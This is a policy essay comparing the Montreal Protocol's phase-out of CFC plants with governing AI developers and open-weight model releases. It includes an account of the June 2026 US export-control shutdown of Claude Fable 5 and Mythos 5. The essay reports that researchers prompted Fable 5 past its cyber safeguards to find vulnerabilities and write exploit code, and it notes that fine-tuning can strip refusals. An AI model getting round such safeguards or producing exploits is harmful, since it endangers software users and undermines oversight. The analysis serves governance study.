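# Open-weight AI models compared with CFC plants: whether governing a few developers still works

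## How CFC production was capped and shut, and what model weights are

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers used for much of the twentieth century in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, plastic foams and industrial cleaning. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited the amount of CFCs each country could make, and within a few years they tightened the limits into a near-total ban. A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could apply the limits to those companies.

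Advanced AI resembles CFC production in that only a few organisations can train the most capable models, a situation known as developer concentration. But some developers publish their finished models on the internet, where anyone can copy them. Governments that hope to control AI through its developers, as they controlled CFCs through chemical firms, need to know what those developers still control after others have copied their models. Answering that requires knowing how CFC production ended and what an AI developer hands over when it publishes a model.

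### What CFCs were for, and who made them

Chemists invented CFCs in 1928 to replace more hazardous refrigerants, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). By the 1980s, their uses varied considerably by country. In the European Community in 1986, aerosols accounted for 52.6 per cent of consumption of the two main varieties, CFC-11 and CFC-12, foam plastics for 31.9 per cent and refrigeration for 10.3 per cent, according to McDonald's *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (1989), a report for the US Department of Energy. In Japan, the largest use was cleaning, mostly of circuit boards and other electronic parts, with a third variety, CFC-113.

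The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, four years after scientists first proposed that the chemicals might harm the ozone layer. Industry saw the ban coming and switched away from CFCs early. Reported output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982. Growth in other uses and other countries then brought output back to 806,476 tonnes by 1987, so banning one use had held output down for about a decade.

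Production was much more concentrated than use. McDonald names seven firms that made CFCs or halons (related chemicals for fire extinguishers) in the United States: DuPont, Allied Signal, Pennwalt, ICI Americas, Kaiser Chemicals, Racon and Great Lakes Chemical. Plants in the European Community and the United States made about three quarters of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that companies reported to the industry's trade association in 1987, though the Soviet Union and China did not report. The Stimson Center repeats a count of 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals in the early days of the ozone problem. That count is probably closer to the number of big Western and Japanese firms than to the world total. China alone eventually had 37 CFC and halon factories to close, based on figures in the World Bank's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007).

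DuPont, the largest producer, made 20 to 25 per cent of the world's CFCs, according to the Environmental Research Foundation's newsletter *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #3* (1986), which also reported the company's new support for worldwide production limits. In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, announced that ozone was thinning across the globe and not just over Antarctica. DuPont said the same month that it would stop making CFCs.

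### What the treaty counted

According to McDonald, under 2 per cent of CFC escapes at the factory, and the rest leaks out when people use, test or throw away the products. The treaty's negotiators still chose to regulate what each country made and traded rather than users, because the users were scattered across millions of workshops, kitchens and cars, and nobody could monitor them.

This required exact definitions. The current wording is in UNEP's *Article 1* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), and it comes down to two lines of arithmetic:

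- production = amount made − amount destroyed by approved methods − amount entirely used up as feedstock for other chemicals
- consumption = production + imports − exports

The feedstock deduction was added after the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 1*. It fits the treaty's logic, since a CFC that a factory turns into another chemical never reaches the atmosphere. Recycled CFC does not count as production either.

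"Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports. In 1986 the European Community made 371,795 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and exported 111,449 tonnes, so its consumption was about 260,000 tonnes plus whatever it imported. Nobody had to track what happened to the CFCs after that. The definition of a controlled substance also excludes any CFC already inside a manufactured product, such as the coolant in a refrigerator. Governments could therefore check compliance from factory records and customs data, but this meant leaving alone the stock of old equipment (the "bank"), which would go on leaking for years.

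Countries then convert tonnes into what the treaty calls calculated levels. Each chemical has an ozone depletion potential, a rating of how much ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. In the 1987 list, CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 are rated 1.0, CFC-113 is rated 0.8 and CFC-115 is rated 0.6. Countries multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its rating and add up the results. The limit applies to the total, so a country could make more of one CFC if it made less of another.

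The original treaty froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and required them to be halved by 1998, but set no date for ending them. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought it forward to 1996. The original text gave developing countries with low consumption per head a ten-year delay. Their later timetable, listed beside the developed countries' in UNEP's *Annex A*, started from a different base.

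| Version | Base level | Steps | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 text, developed countries | 1986 | freeze from July 1989; 20% cut from July 1993; 50% cut from July 1998 | none |
| London 1990, developed countries | 1986 | 50% cut from 1995; 85% cut from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen 1992, developed countries | 1986 | 75% cut from 1994 | 1996 |
| Developing countries | average of 1995–97 | freeze from July 1999; 50% cut from 2005; 85% cut from 2007 | 2010 |

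Even after the limit on CFC production reached zero, the parties could exempt essential uses, mainly asthma inhalers. During the 75 per cent step, the article on CFCs that UNEP publishes also allowed producing countries to make an extra amount, up to a tenth of their 1986 output, to supply developing countries.

### How the plants closed

The treaty held each country to a national total and let it decide how to comply. It did not order any particular plant to shut. Countries could also transfer production rights to one another, so a multinational company could close an underused plant in one country and keep a busier one running in another.

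In the United States, the EPA (1992), the federal environmental regulator, gave each company that had made or imported these chemicals in the baseline years an allowance, then cut the allowances year by year. Companies could sell allowances to one another, but the seller lost an extra one per cent of the amount it sold, so every trade slightly reduced the total. A few companies held most of the starting allowances. For consumption of CFC-11, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists about 32,000 tonnes for DuPont, 22,700 for Allied-Signal, 21,700 for Elf Atochem, a French-owned group that had been buying American producers, and under 1,700 for ICI Americas.

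According to UN figures in Seattle Central College's *US Production of Group I CFCs*, American output, weighted by ozone depletion potential, was 320,436 tonnes in 1989, the year the freeze began. It fell to 199,697 tonnes in 1990, well before any cut was due, then to 34,728 in 1995 and 676 in 1996.

Poorer countries wanted to be paid to phase out CFCs, so the parties set up the Multilateral Fund at their London meeting. Through it, richer countries cover developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the difference between what a phase-out costs and what the country would have spent anyway. The parties also added ten more CFCs to the controlled list at that meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (1999). Contributions to the Fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center.

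China was the biggest case. In 1999 the Fund approved $150 million to close every CFC factory in the country over ten years, the environmental news service edie reported at the time. The World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, the record of the project that carried out the closures, lists China's 1997 CFC output as 50,351 tonnes, weighted by ozone depletion potential. The approved funding comes to about $3 per kilogram of annual production.

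Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes how the money reached the factories. The government issued CFC production quotas that shrank every year, and a factory could sell its quota to another producer or back to the state. For halons, the government held annual auctions. Each factory named a price per kilogram for closing all or part of a production line, and officials ranked the offers and paid the lowest ones until that year's money ran out.

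These methods replaced an earlier attempt that had gone badly. Until 1997 the central government relied mainly on circulars that were often vague and lacked penalties, and in 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting substances exceeded the country's own target by 94 per cent. Zhao and Ortolano also found that more than 1,000 small foam manufacturers had received no money from the Fund, and that many had never heard of it or of the CFC rules. Quotas and auctions worked on the producers, but the foam makers were much harder to reach.

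On 1 July 2007 China shut five of its last six CFC plants at a ceremony near Shanghai. Output fell to about 550 tonnes a year, for inhalers, from a peak of 55,000 in 1998. (A later account, World Bank (2014), has all six closing that day.)

Russia posed a different problem because its idle plants could have started up again. A World Bank project document puts Russian output of all ozone-depleting substances at 118,000 tonnes in 1990 and 12,070 in 1998. According to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*, Russia held 47 per cent of the world's latent production capacity. Ten governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, put up $26.2 million to remove it. Seven companies received $17.3 million in compensation, but only after inspectors had confirmed that the plants were closed, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone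 depleting substances*. The World Bank then agreed to monitor the sites for five years.

India, which bargained harder, asked for $250 million, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million, but the Fund agreed to $82 million over ten years for four producers, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). The grant compensated the producers for keeping CFC production under a limit that fell each year.

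### Substitutes and the trade bar

Two other things made the cuts bearable and staying outside the treaty unattractive. The first was that companies found replacements. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026), an essay on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that the threat of deep cuts drove companies to develop them. It rejects as almost entirely wrong the common account that the ozone problem was easy because replacements already existed in 1987.

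McDonald's report, written at the time, supports the essay for most uses of CFCs but not for aerosols. Spray-can makers had cheap alternatives, and Europe could have more or less met the original 50 per cent cut just by giving up CFC aerosols. For refrigeration and air conditioning, ICI had only announced plans for a plant to make HFC-134a, an important substitute for CFC-12 in car air conditioners. Safety testing was also still under way. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reports that eight rival CFC producers, including DuPont, agreed to share toxicity results on another candidate. It helped that the companies losing the CFC market often expected to sell the replacements.

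The second was trade. From January 1990 parties to the treaty could not import CFCs from countries outside it, and from January 1993 they could not export CFCs to those countries. The treaty also provided for a ban on imports of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and left open a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which might have covered televisions and computers. A country that stayed out of the treaty could make as many CFCs as it liked, but would have fewer and fewer places to sell them.

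The threat to trade had some influence on China's decision to ratify. Zhao and Ortolano describe an argument between ministries. The Ministry of Light Industry, which oversaw refrigerator makers, pressed for ratification because Chinese refrigerators would otherwise lose their export markets. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about closing factories, most of which were new. The ministries agreed to hold out for financial help, and China ratified in June 1991, after the London meeting had created the Fund. Zhao and Ortolano rank the money first among China's reasons and treat trade as secondary. Trade could easily have mattered more to a country with a smaller chemical industry and more exports.

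### The return of CFC-11

CFC production was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that it had resumed.

Air samples from remote measuring stations showed that the concentration of CFC-11 declined at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, and that the decline then slowed by about half. The gap between northern and southern concentrations widened at the same time, which suggested a source in the northern hemisphere. Estimates from a simple model of the atmosphere indicated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. The true rise might have been as little as half that, because shifts in high-altitude air circulation could explain part of the signal. Emissions from old equipment did not seem able to account for the rise, and countries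 had reported almost no production since 2006, so the most likely explanation was unreported new production.

Finding the source took another year. A team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China, and weather models to trace where the polluted air had come from. Its 2019 paper in *Nature* found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher (give or take 3,000) in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The network had too few stations to locate the rest.

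The Stimson Center notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, had separately traced the emissions to illegal production and use of CFC-11 in China through investigations on the ground. Press reports pointed to small foam makers. In an unusual step described in Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, the Chinese embassy in London wrote to the *Guardian* to say that the government would find and stop any illegal production.

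The emissions then fell about as fast as they had risen. Montzka and his co-workers reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. So an illegal industry ran for about five years before scientists reported it, and continued at scale for perhaps another year or so. The damage was modest. EFCTC, a European trade body for the fluorocarbon industry and so not neutral, put the extra emissions at about one per cent of stratospheric chlorine. The foam makers needed a steady supply of new CFC-11, and when that supply stopped, most of the excess emissions stopped too.

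### Training, weights and running a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, generates text by repeating a long calculation. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation multiplies and adds using billions of stored numbers, called weights, to produce a probability for each token that might come next. The system then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

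A model's weights are set by training. Engineers start with random numbers, feed in text, and compare the model's prediction at each point with the token that came next. A procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. After trillions of these comparisons, the model predicts text well and has learned a great deal about the world. Later rounds of training use examples of good answers, or tasks that a program or a person can score, to turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Everything the model learns in training, including its tendency to refuse some requests, is stored in the weights.

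The cost is easy to estimate. For a standard model, training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, is a convenient example because the company published the figures: the largest version has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

and Meta used up to 16,000 of the best chips then on sale to get through them. The product of all this effort, at two bytes per weight, is a file of about 810 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

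Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. It takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, and many newer models need less computation because they use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The big Llama model, slightly compressed, runs on a single server with eight high-end chips, and much smaller models run on a laptop. Each answer takes little computation, but a company serving millions of people needs many servers.

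Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further to change what it does, for instance to make it better at legal drafting or to alter which requests it refuses. It uses the same arithmetic as the original training but far less text. Fine-tuning the Llama model on 10 million tokens would take less than a millionth of the computation that Meta used to train it. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, and doesn't require access to that model's weights.

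With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners run. A customer sends text to the model and gets text back. The developer can log requests, block some of them, cancel an account, or withdraw the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the fine-tuning runs on those servers and the customer never receives the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model puts the file of weights online for anyone to download. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, fine-tune it and share copies without contacting the developer again. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it takes legal action, and the file will still run for someone who ignores it. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Developers often withhold the training data and much of the software that produced the weights, so people who download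 the model can use and change it but can't repeat its training.

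## What a CFC plant and a set of model weights have in common, and where they differ

The Montreal Protocol could work through producers because foam makers and other users had to keep buying new CFCs from them. Whether AI developers hold a similar position depends on which part of their business corresponds to the CFC plant. It could be the training run that creates a model, the data centre that runs a closed model for customers, or the file of weights.

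### Which part of AI is the plant

From the outside, the training run is the part of AI development that looks most like a chemical plant. It fills a large building with scarce equipment, and few organisations can pay for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, cites the world's move from CFCs to safer chemicals in its case for banning the largest training runs. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries could start with their own moratoriums, since they oversee most advanced AI development.

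A CFC plant has to keep running to supply its customers, but a finished model needs no more training to work. If Meta had demolished its data centre the day after it finished Llama 3.1, the model would have worked just as well on other machines. A ban on training therefore prevents new models without affecting existing ones, much as a ban on building new CFC factories would have left the old ones running.

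The data centre that serves a closed model is a better match for a CFC plant. It computes each answer on request, so the operator has to make the product continuously. When the operator switches the model off, supply stops within minutes. This is easier than closing a CFC plant, because customers have no bank of the product to go on using. But they keep the answers they have already received, which may include working code, a list of software flaws, or enough text to train another model by distillation.

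Weights are awkward to classify because they are both a product and the means of supplying more of it. A refrigerator contains CFCs but can't make more, whereas anyone with a file of weights can use it to produce answers and can also copy it. Copying the 810-gigabyte Llama 3.1 file over a one-gigabit connection takes just under two hours.

| What a government closes | What stops | What carries on |
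|---|---|---|
| A CFC plant | New CFCs from that plant | Leaks from the bank, until it is empty |
| A training site | The next model | Every model already trained |
| The servers running a closed model | New answers from that model | Answers that customers already have |
| A publisher's download page | Downloads from that page | Existing copies, and new copies made from them |

### What is left after production stops

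Scientists who study CFC banks treat them as a stock with flows in and out. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, use this account:

bank this year = bank last year × (1 − fraction released) + production this year × (1 − fraction emitted at once)

When production falls to zero, only the first term is left. A bank of 1,000 tonnes that leaks 5 per cent a year shrinks to 1,000 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 599 tonnes, after ten years. It takes about thirteen and a half years to halve.

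The 5 per cent is a round number for illustration. Real leak rates vary widely with the equipment, according to *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022). Spray cans and solvents release everything within about two years. Commercial-type refrigeration systems, which have joints and seals that leak, lose roughly 10 to 20 per cent a year, while some insulating foams lose as little as 2 per cent. After ten years, the same 1,000 tonnes would fall to between about 107 and 349 tonnes in the refrigeration systems, and to about 817 tonnes in the slowest-leaking foams. All these sums assume that the leak rate stays constant, nobody makes more CFCs, and nobody collects and destroys the old equipment.

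The 2020 study estimated that leaving the CFC bank alone would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years, compared with destroying the whole bank in 2020. For CFC-11 alone, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, expect another 980,000 tonnes to escape between 2025 and 2100, with a range of 600,000 to 1.5 million. They also find that better handling of discarded products could prevent up to half of the emissions. Still, the bank can't release more than people put into it, and destroying the gas in an old refrigerator removes that gas for good.

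Copies of weights follow a different rule:

copies next year = copies this year × (1 − fraction deleted + new copies made per existing copy)

Once the first copies are out, the equation doesn't depend on the publisher. If people copy the file faster than they delete it, the number of copies grows, even if the publisher has gone out of business. Running a model doesn't use it up.

Suppose 1,000 people hold a model that a government wants to eliminate, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it. On average ten copies would remain, which would be an excellent result for CFC recovery, but the chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If every holder then passed the file to one new person in each round, the ten copies would become more than 1,000 in seven rounds. For an even chance of eliminating every copy, each holder would need about a 99.93 per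 cent chance of deleting theirs.

This calculation assumes that the holders decide independently and with the same odds, that nobody makes further copies during the purge, that the authorities know who all the holders are, and that anyone who kept a copy would be willing to share it. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, since many holders would be responding to the same law or the same frightening news. If all 1,000 acted as one, the chance of eliminating every copy would be 99 per cent. But a single holder who will never delete the file reduces the chance to zero, and a model dangerous enough to ban would probably attract at least one. With only ten independent holders, the chance is about 90 per cent, so a government that catches a small leak early is in a much better position than one facing a public release.

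Eliminating every copy is also a strict standard. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual misusers, although determined people can still find copies elsewhere. Stored weights also do no harm until somebody runs them, whereas an abandoned refrigerator leaks CFCs on its own.

Finding the remaining copies is harder than finding CFCs, however. Air-monitoring stations eventually exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, but a model running on a private server emits nothing comparable. CFC-11 is also the same molecule everywhere, so a treaty can name it and a customs laboratory can test for it. Copies of a model can differ because fine-tuning changes the weights, and an inspector searching for an exact match to the original would miss an altered version. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI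 Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how people modify a published model, upload the result, and modify it again, until its creator knows little about what is in circulation.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government had the power to keep two AI models switched off, much as it might have shut a CFC plant. The American developer Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

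According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trouble began when Amazon reported that its researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that were already known.

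At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It directed the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not cover American customers, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours it had disabled both models for everyone, while its older models stayed online.

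The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation about goods that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

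It is doubtful that answering a prompt typed in Toronto counts as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, makes the case against the department in more detail. A Fable user sees only a reply, never the weights or the source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to that user. Commerce could point to distillation, since a foreign laboratory might collect enough replies to train its own model. The essay calls this argument weak because programmers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet export rules do not treat giving the program to a foreign national in the United States as an export for that reason.

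Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. Customers never received the weights of Fable 5, however, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its ordinary users. The export rules also have an exception for widely disseminated software. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used it for Fable 5, and the case for applying it to weights that anyone can download seems stronger. American export law may therefore restrict weights most effectively while they are private, and much less effectively once a developer publishes them.

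The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

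The shutdown was much quicker than that of China's CFC factories, which took about a decade to close and needed $150 million from other countries. Fable 5 went offline on a Friday evening. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter, unlike a licence application, had not needed review by other departments. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

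Those tools worked because Anthropic's customers needed its servers, or those of its cloud partners, for every answer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who pointed out that the export limits on strong encryption in the 1990s had generally failed. People could copy encryption software and pass it on, so that history is probably a better guide to open-weight models than to Fable 5.

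The shutdown may also not have removed the ability that had alarmed the government. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Every model it tested could reproduce the code for exploiting the one flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests covered only the reported flaws, not everything Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do. But Kimi comes from Moonshot, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, and a letter to Moonshot could not remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who had downloaded it. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives had asked whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had similar capabilities.

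### What a developer gives up on release

Toh and Jain list what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, set limits, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy. Anthropic used several of these controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the space of a month.

| Control | What Anthropic did with its hosted models | What a publisher can do about a downloaded copy |
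|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Kept Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards | Nothing: the holder's requests never reach the publisher |
| Limit | Capped Fable 5 at half of many subscribers' weekly allowance for its first week back | Nothing: the holder can run it as much as their hardware allows |
| Patch | Added a filter against the technique Amazon had reported | Release a new version, which the holder can ignore |
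| Revoke | Restored Mythos 5 only to approved organisations at first | Sue over a breach of the licence, while the file still runs |
| Withdraw | Disabled both models for everyone within hours | Take down its own download page |

Anthropic could patch its filter for every customer at once because the filter ran on the same service as Fable 5. The filter was a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also interrupted harmless programming work more often, a trade-off Anthropic accepted. A publisher can release a similar filter alongside its weights, but someone running the model at home can leave it out.

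Bengio and colleagues write that "once released, model weights cannot be recalled". They explain that a company that hosts a model can roll out a fix to everyone, while a company that publishes the weights cannot guarantee that users will install an update. Other developers who build a published model into their products also inherit its flaws.

Closed models can lose these controls too if someone steals the weights. The same review found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen copy would work like a downloaded one, and the thief would have no commercial reputation to protect. The power that Commerce used in June therefore depended on both Anthropic's security and its decision to keep the weights private.

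### Whether CFCs were an easy case

Even if the comparison between plants and hosted models holds, CFCs may be a poor guide to harder problems. In a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by Tom Dlal marking the treaty's anniversary, one commenter called the ozone problem "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because the industry was heavily concentrated, had very few plants and could switch to substitutes without much trouble. Another participant replied that it had still taken a joint decision and international cooperation. They added that AI was concentrated too, in a handful of leading laboratories in one country, and that pausing them for a while wouldn't be that hard if people wanted to.

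The objection is only partly right about the history. A few firms dominated production, but substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration weren't ready in 1987, and China alone had dozens of factories to close. The reply is right that concentration wasn't enough by itself, since governments still had to negotiate the limits, the trade restrictions and the payments.

The shutdown in June 2026 supports part of the reply's claim about AI. A single government department stopped one of the world's most capable models with an export letter, without a treaty. But the model's developer was American, and the idea that all the developers that matter are in one country was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. Bengio and colleagues describe Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open-weight models, and Washington can't switch off a model in China with an export letter. Stopping developers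 in both countries would take the kind of joint decision that the CFC treaty needed.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific agreement about the risk, identifiable alternatives, and money and technology for poorer countries. It considers AI harder to govern because it moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. The lack of an alternative may be the hardest of these problems to solve. People who bought refrigerators didn't much care which gas kept their food cold, so manufacturers could change the gas without losing customers. With AI, the dangerous ability and the useful one can be the same. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to the June letter was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Security teams use AI models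 for that work every day, so a model that couldn't do it would be a poor replacement for them.

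## The view that one public release undoes control over the other developers

The US government could switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers had never received its weights. On 16 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it said came close to Fable's performance. Eleven days later it put the weights online. Releases like this one support the pessimistic view that if a single capable developer publishes its weights, rules for all the others achieve little.

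### The argument

In its strongest form the argument has four steps:

- At least one developer with a capable model will publish the weights.
- The published model will be good enough for the uses that worry governments, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons.
- Nobody can recall it.
- Rules that bind the other developers therefore only delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

A hypothetical example shows why one developer's willingness to publish matters so much. Suppose ten developers can train a capable model, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of publishing one in any given year. The chance that at least one publishes within the year is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a law stops nine of them completely, the tenth still has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of publishing within five years. When any member of a group can take a step that nobody can undo, the decision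 falls to whichever member is most willing to take it, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

People who accept parts of this argument disagree about where it leads. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible and concludes that developers should study likely attackers more carefully before they publish. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) agrees that a downloaded model has no "kill switch". But he thinks an American ban on open-weight models would be a big mistake because Chinese ones would keep spreading through other countries, which is close to the one-publisher argument.

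Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead sees the lone publisher as a reason to extend the rules to everyone. In a July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that nobody can withdraw weights after their release, so safety testing would have to be global and "even the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) "would need to be on board".

### Kimi K3

Moonshot described Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1, but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot stores each weight in about half a byte. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported on the day the weights were released that the full download was 1.56 terabytes.

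Copying that much over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours. Running the model takes more than a home computer, but eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have enough memory to hold it. In late November they rented for $7.19 per chip per hour, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so a server with eight would cost about $58 an hour.

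K3 came closer to the American models on some tasks than on others. Moonshot's own published comparison appears in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model's hacking ability with the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Test | Reported by | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Moonshot | 88.3 | Fable 5: 88.0; GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 |
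| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | Moonshot | 91.2 | Fable 5: 88.0; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90.4 |
| Expert exam questions, without tools (HLE) | Moonshot | 43.5 | Fable 5: 53.3; GPT-5.6 Sol: 44.5 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | Moonshot | 23.4 | Fable 5: 28.6; GPT-5.6 Sol: 32.3 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached out of 32 | CAISI | 17 | 28.5 |
| Same attack, completed runs | CAISI | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best |
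| Flaws in Chrome's code engine turned into full control of the target | CAISI | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Moonshot had an interest in making K3 look good, and Fable 5's safeguards may have helped it do so. On one coding test, Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35 per cent of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable 5's score. CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The two sets of results could both be right. K3 was roughly level with the best American models at much office and programming work, but far behind them at breaking into computers.

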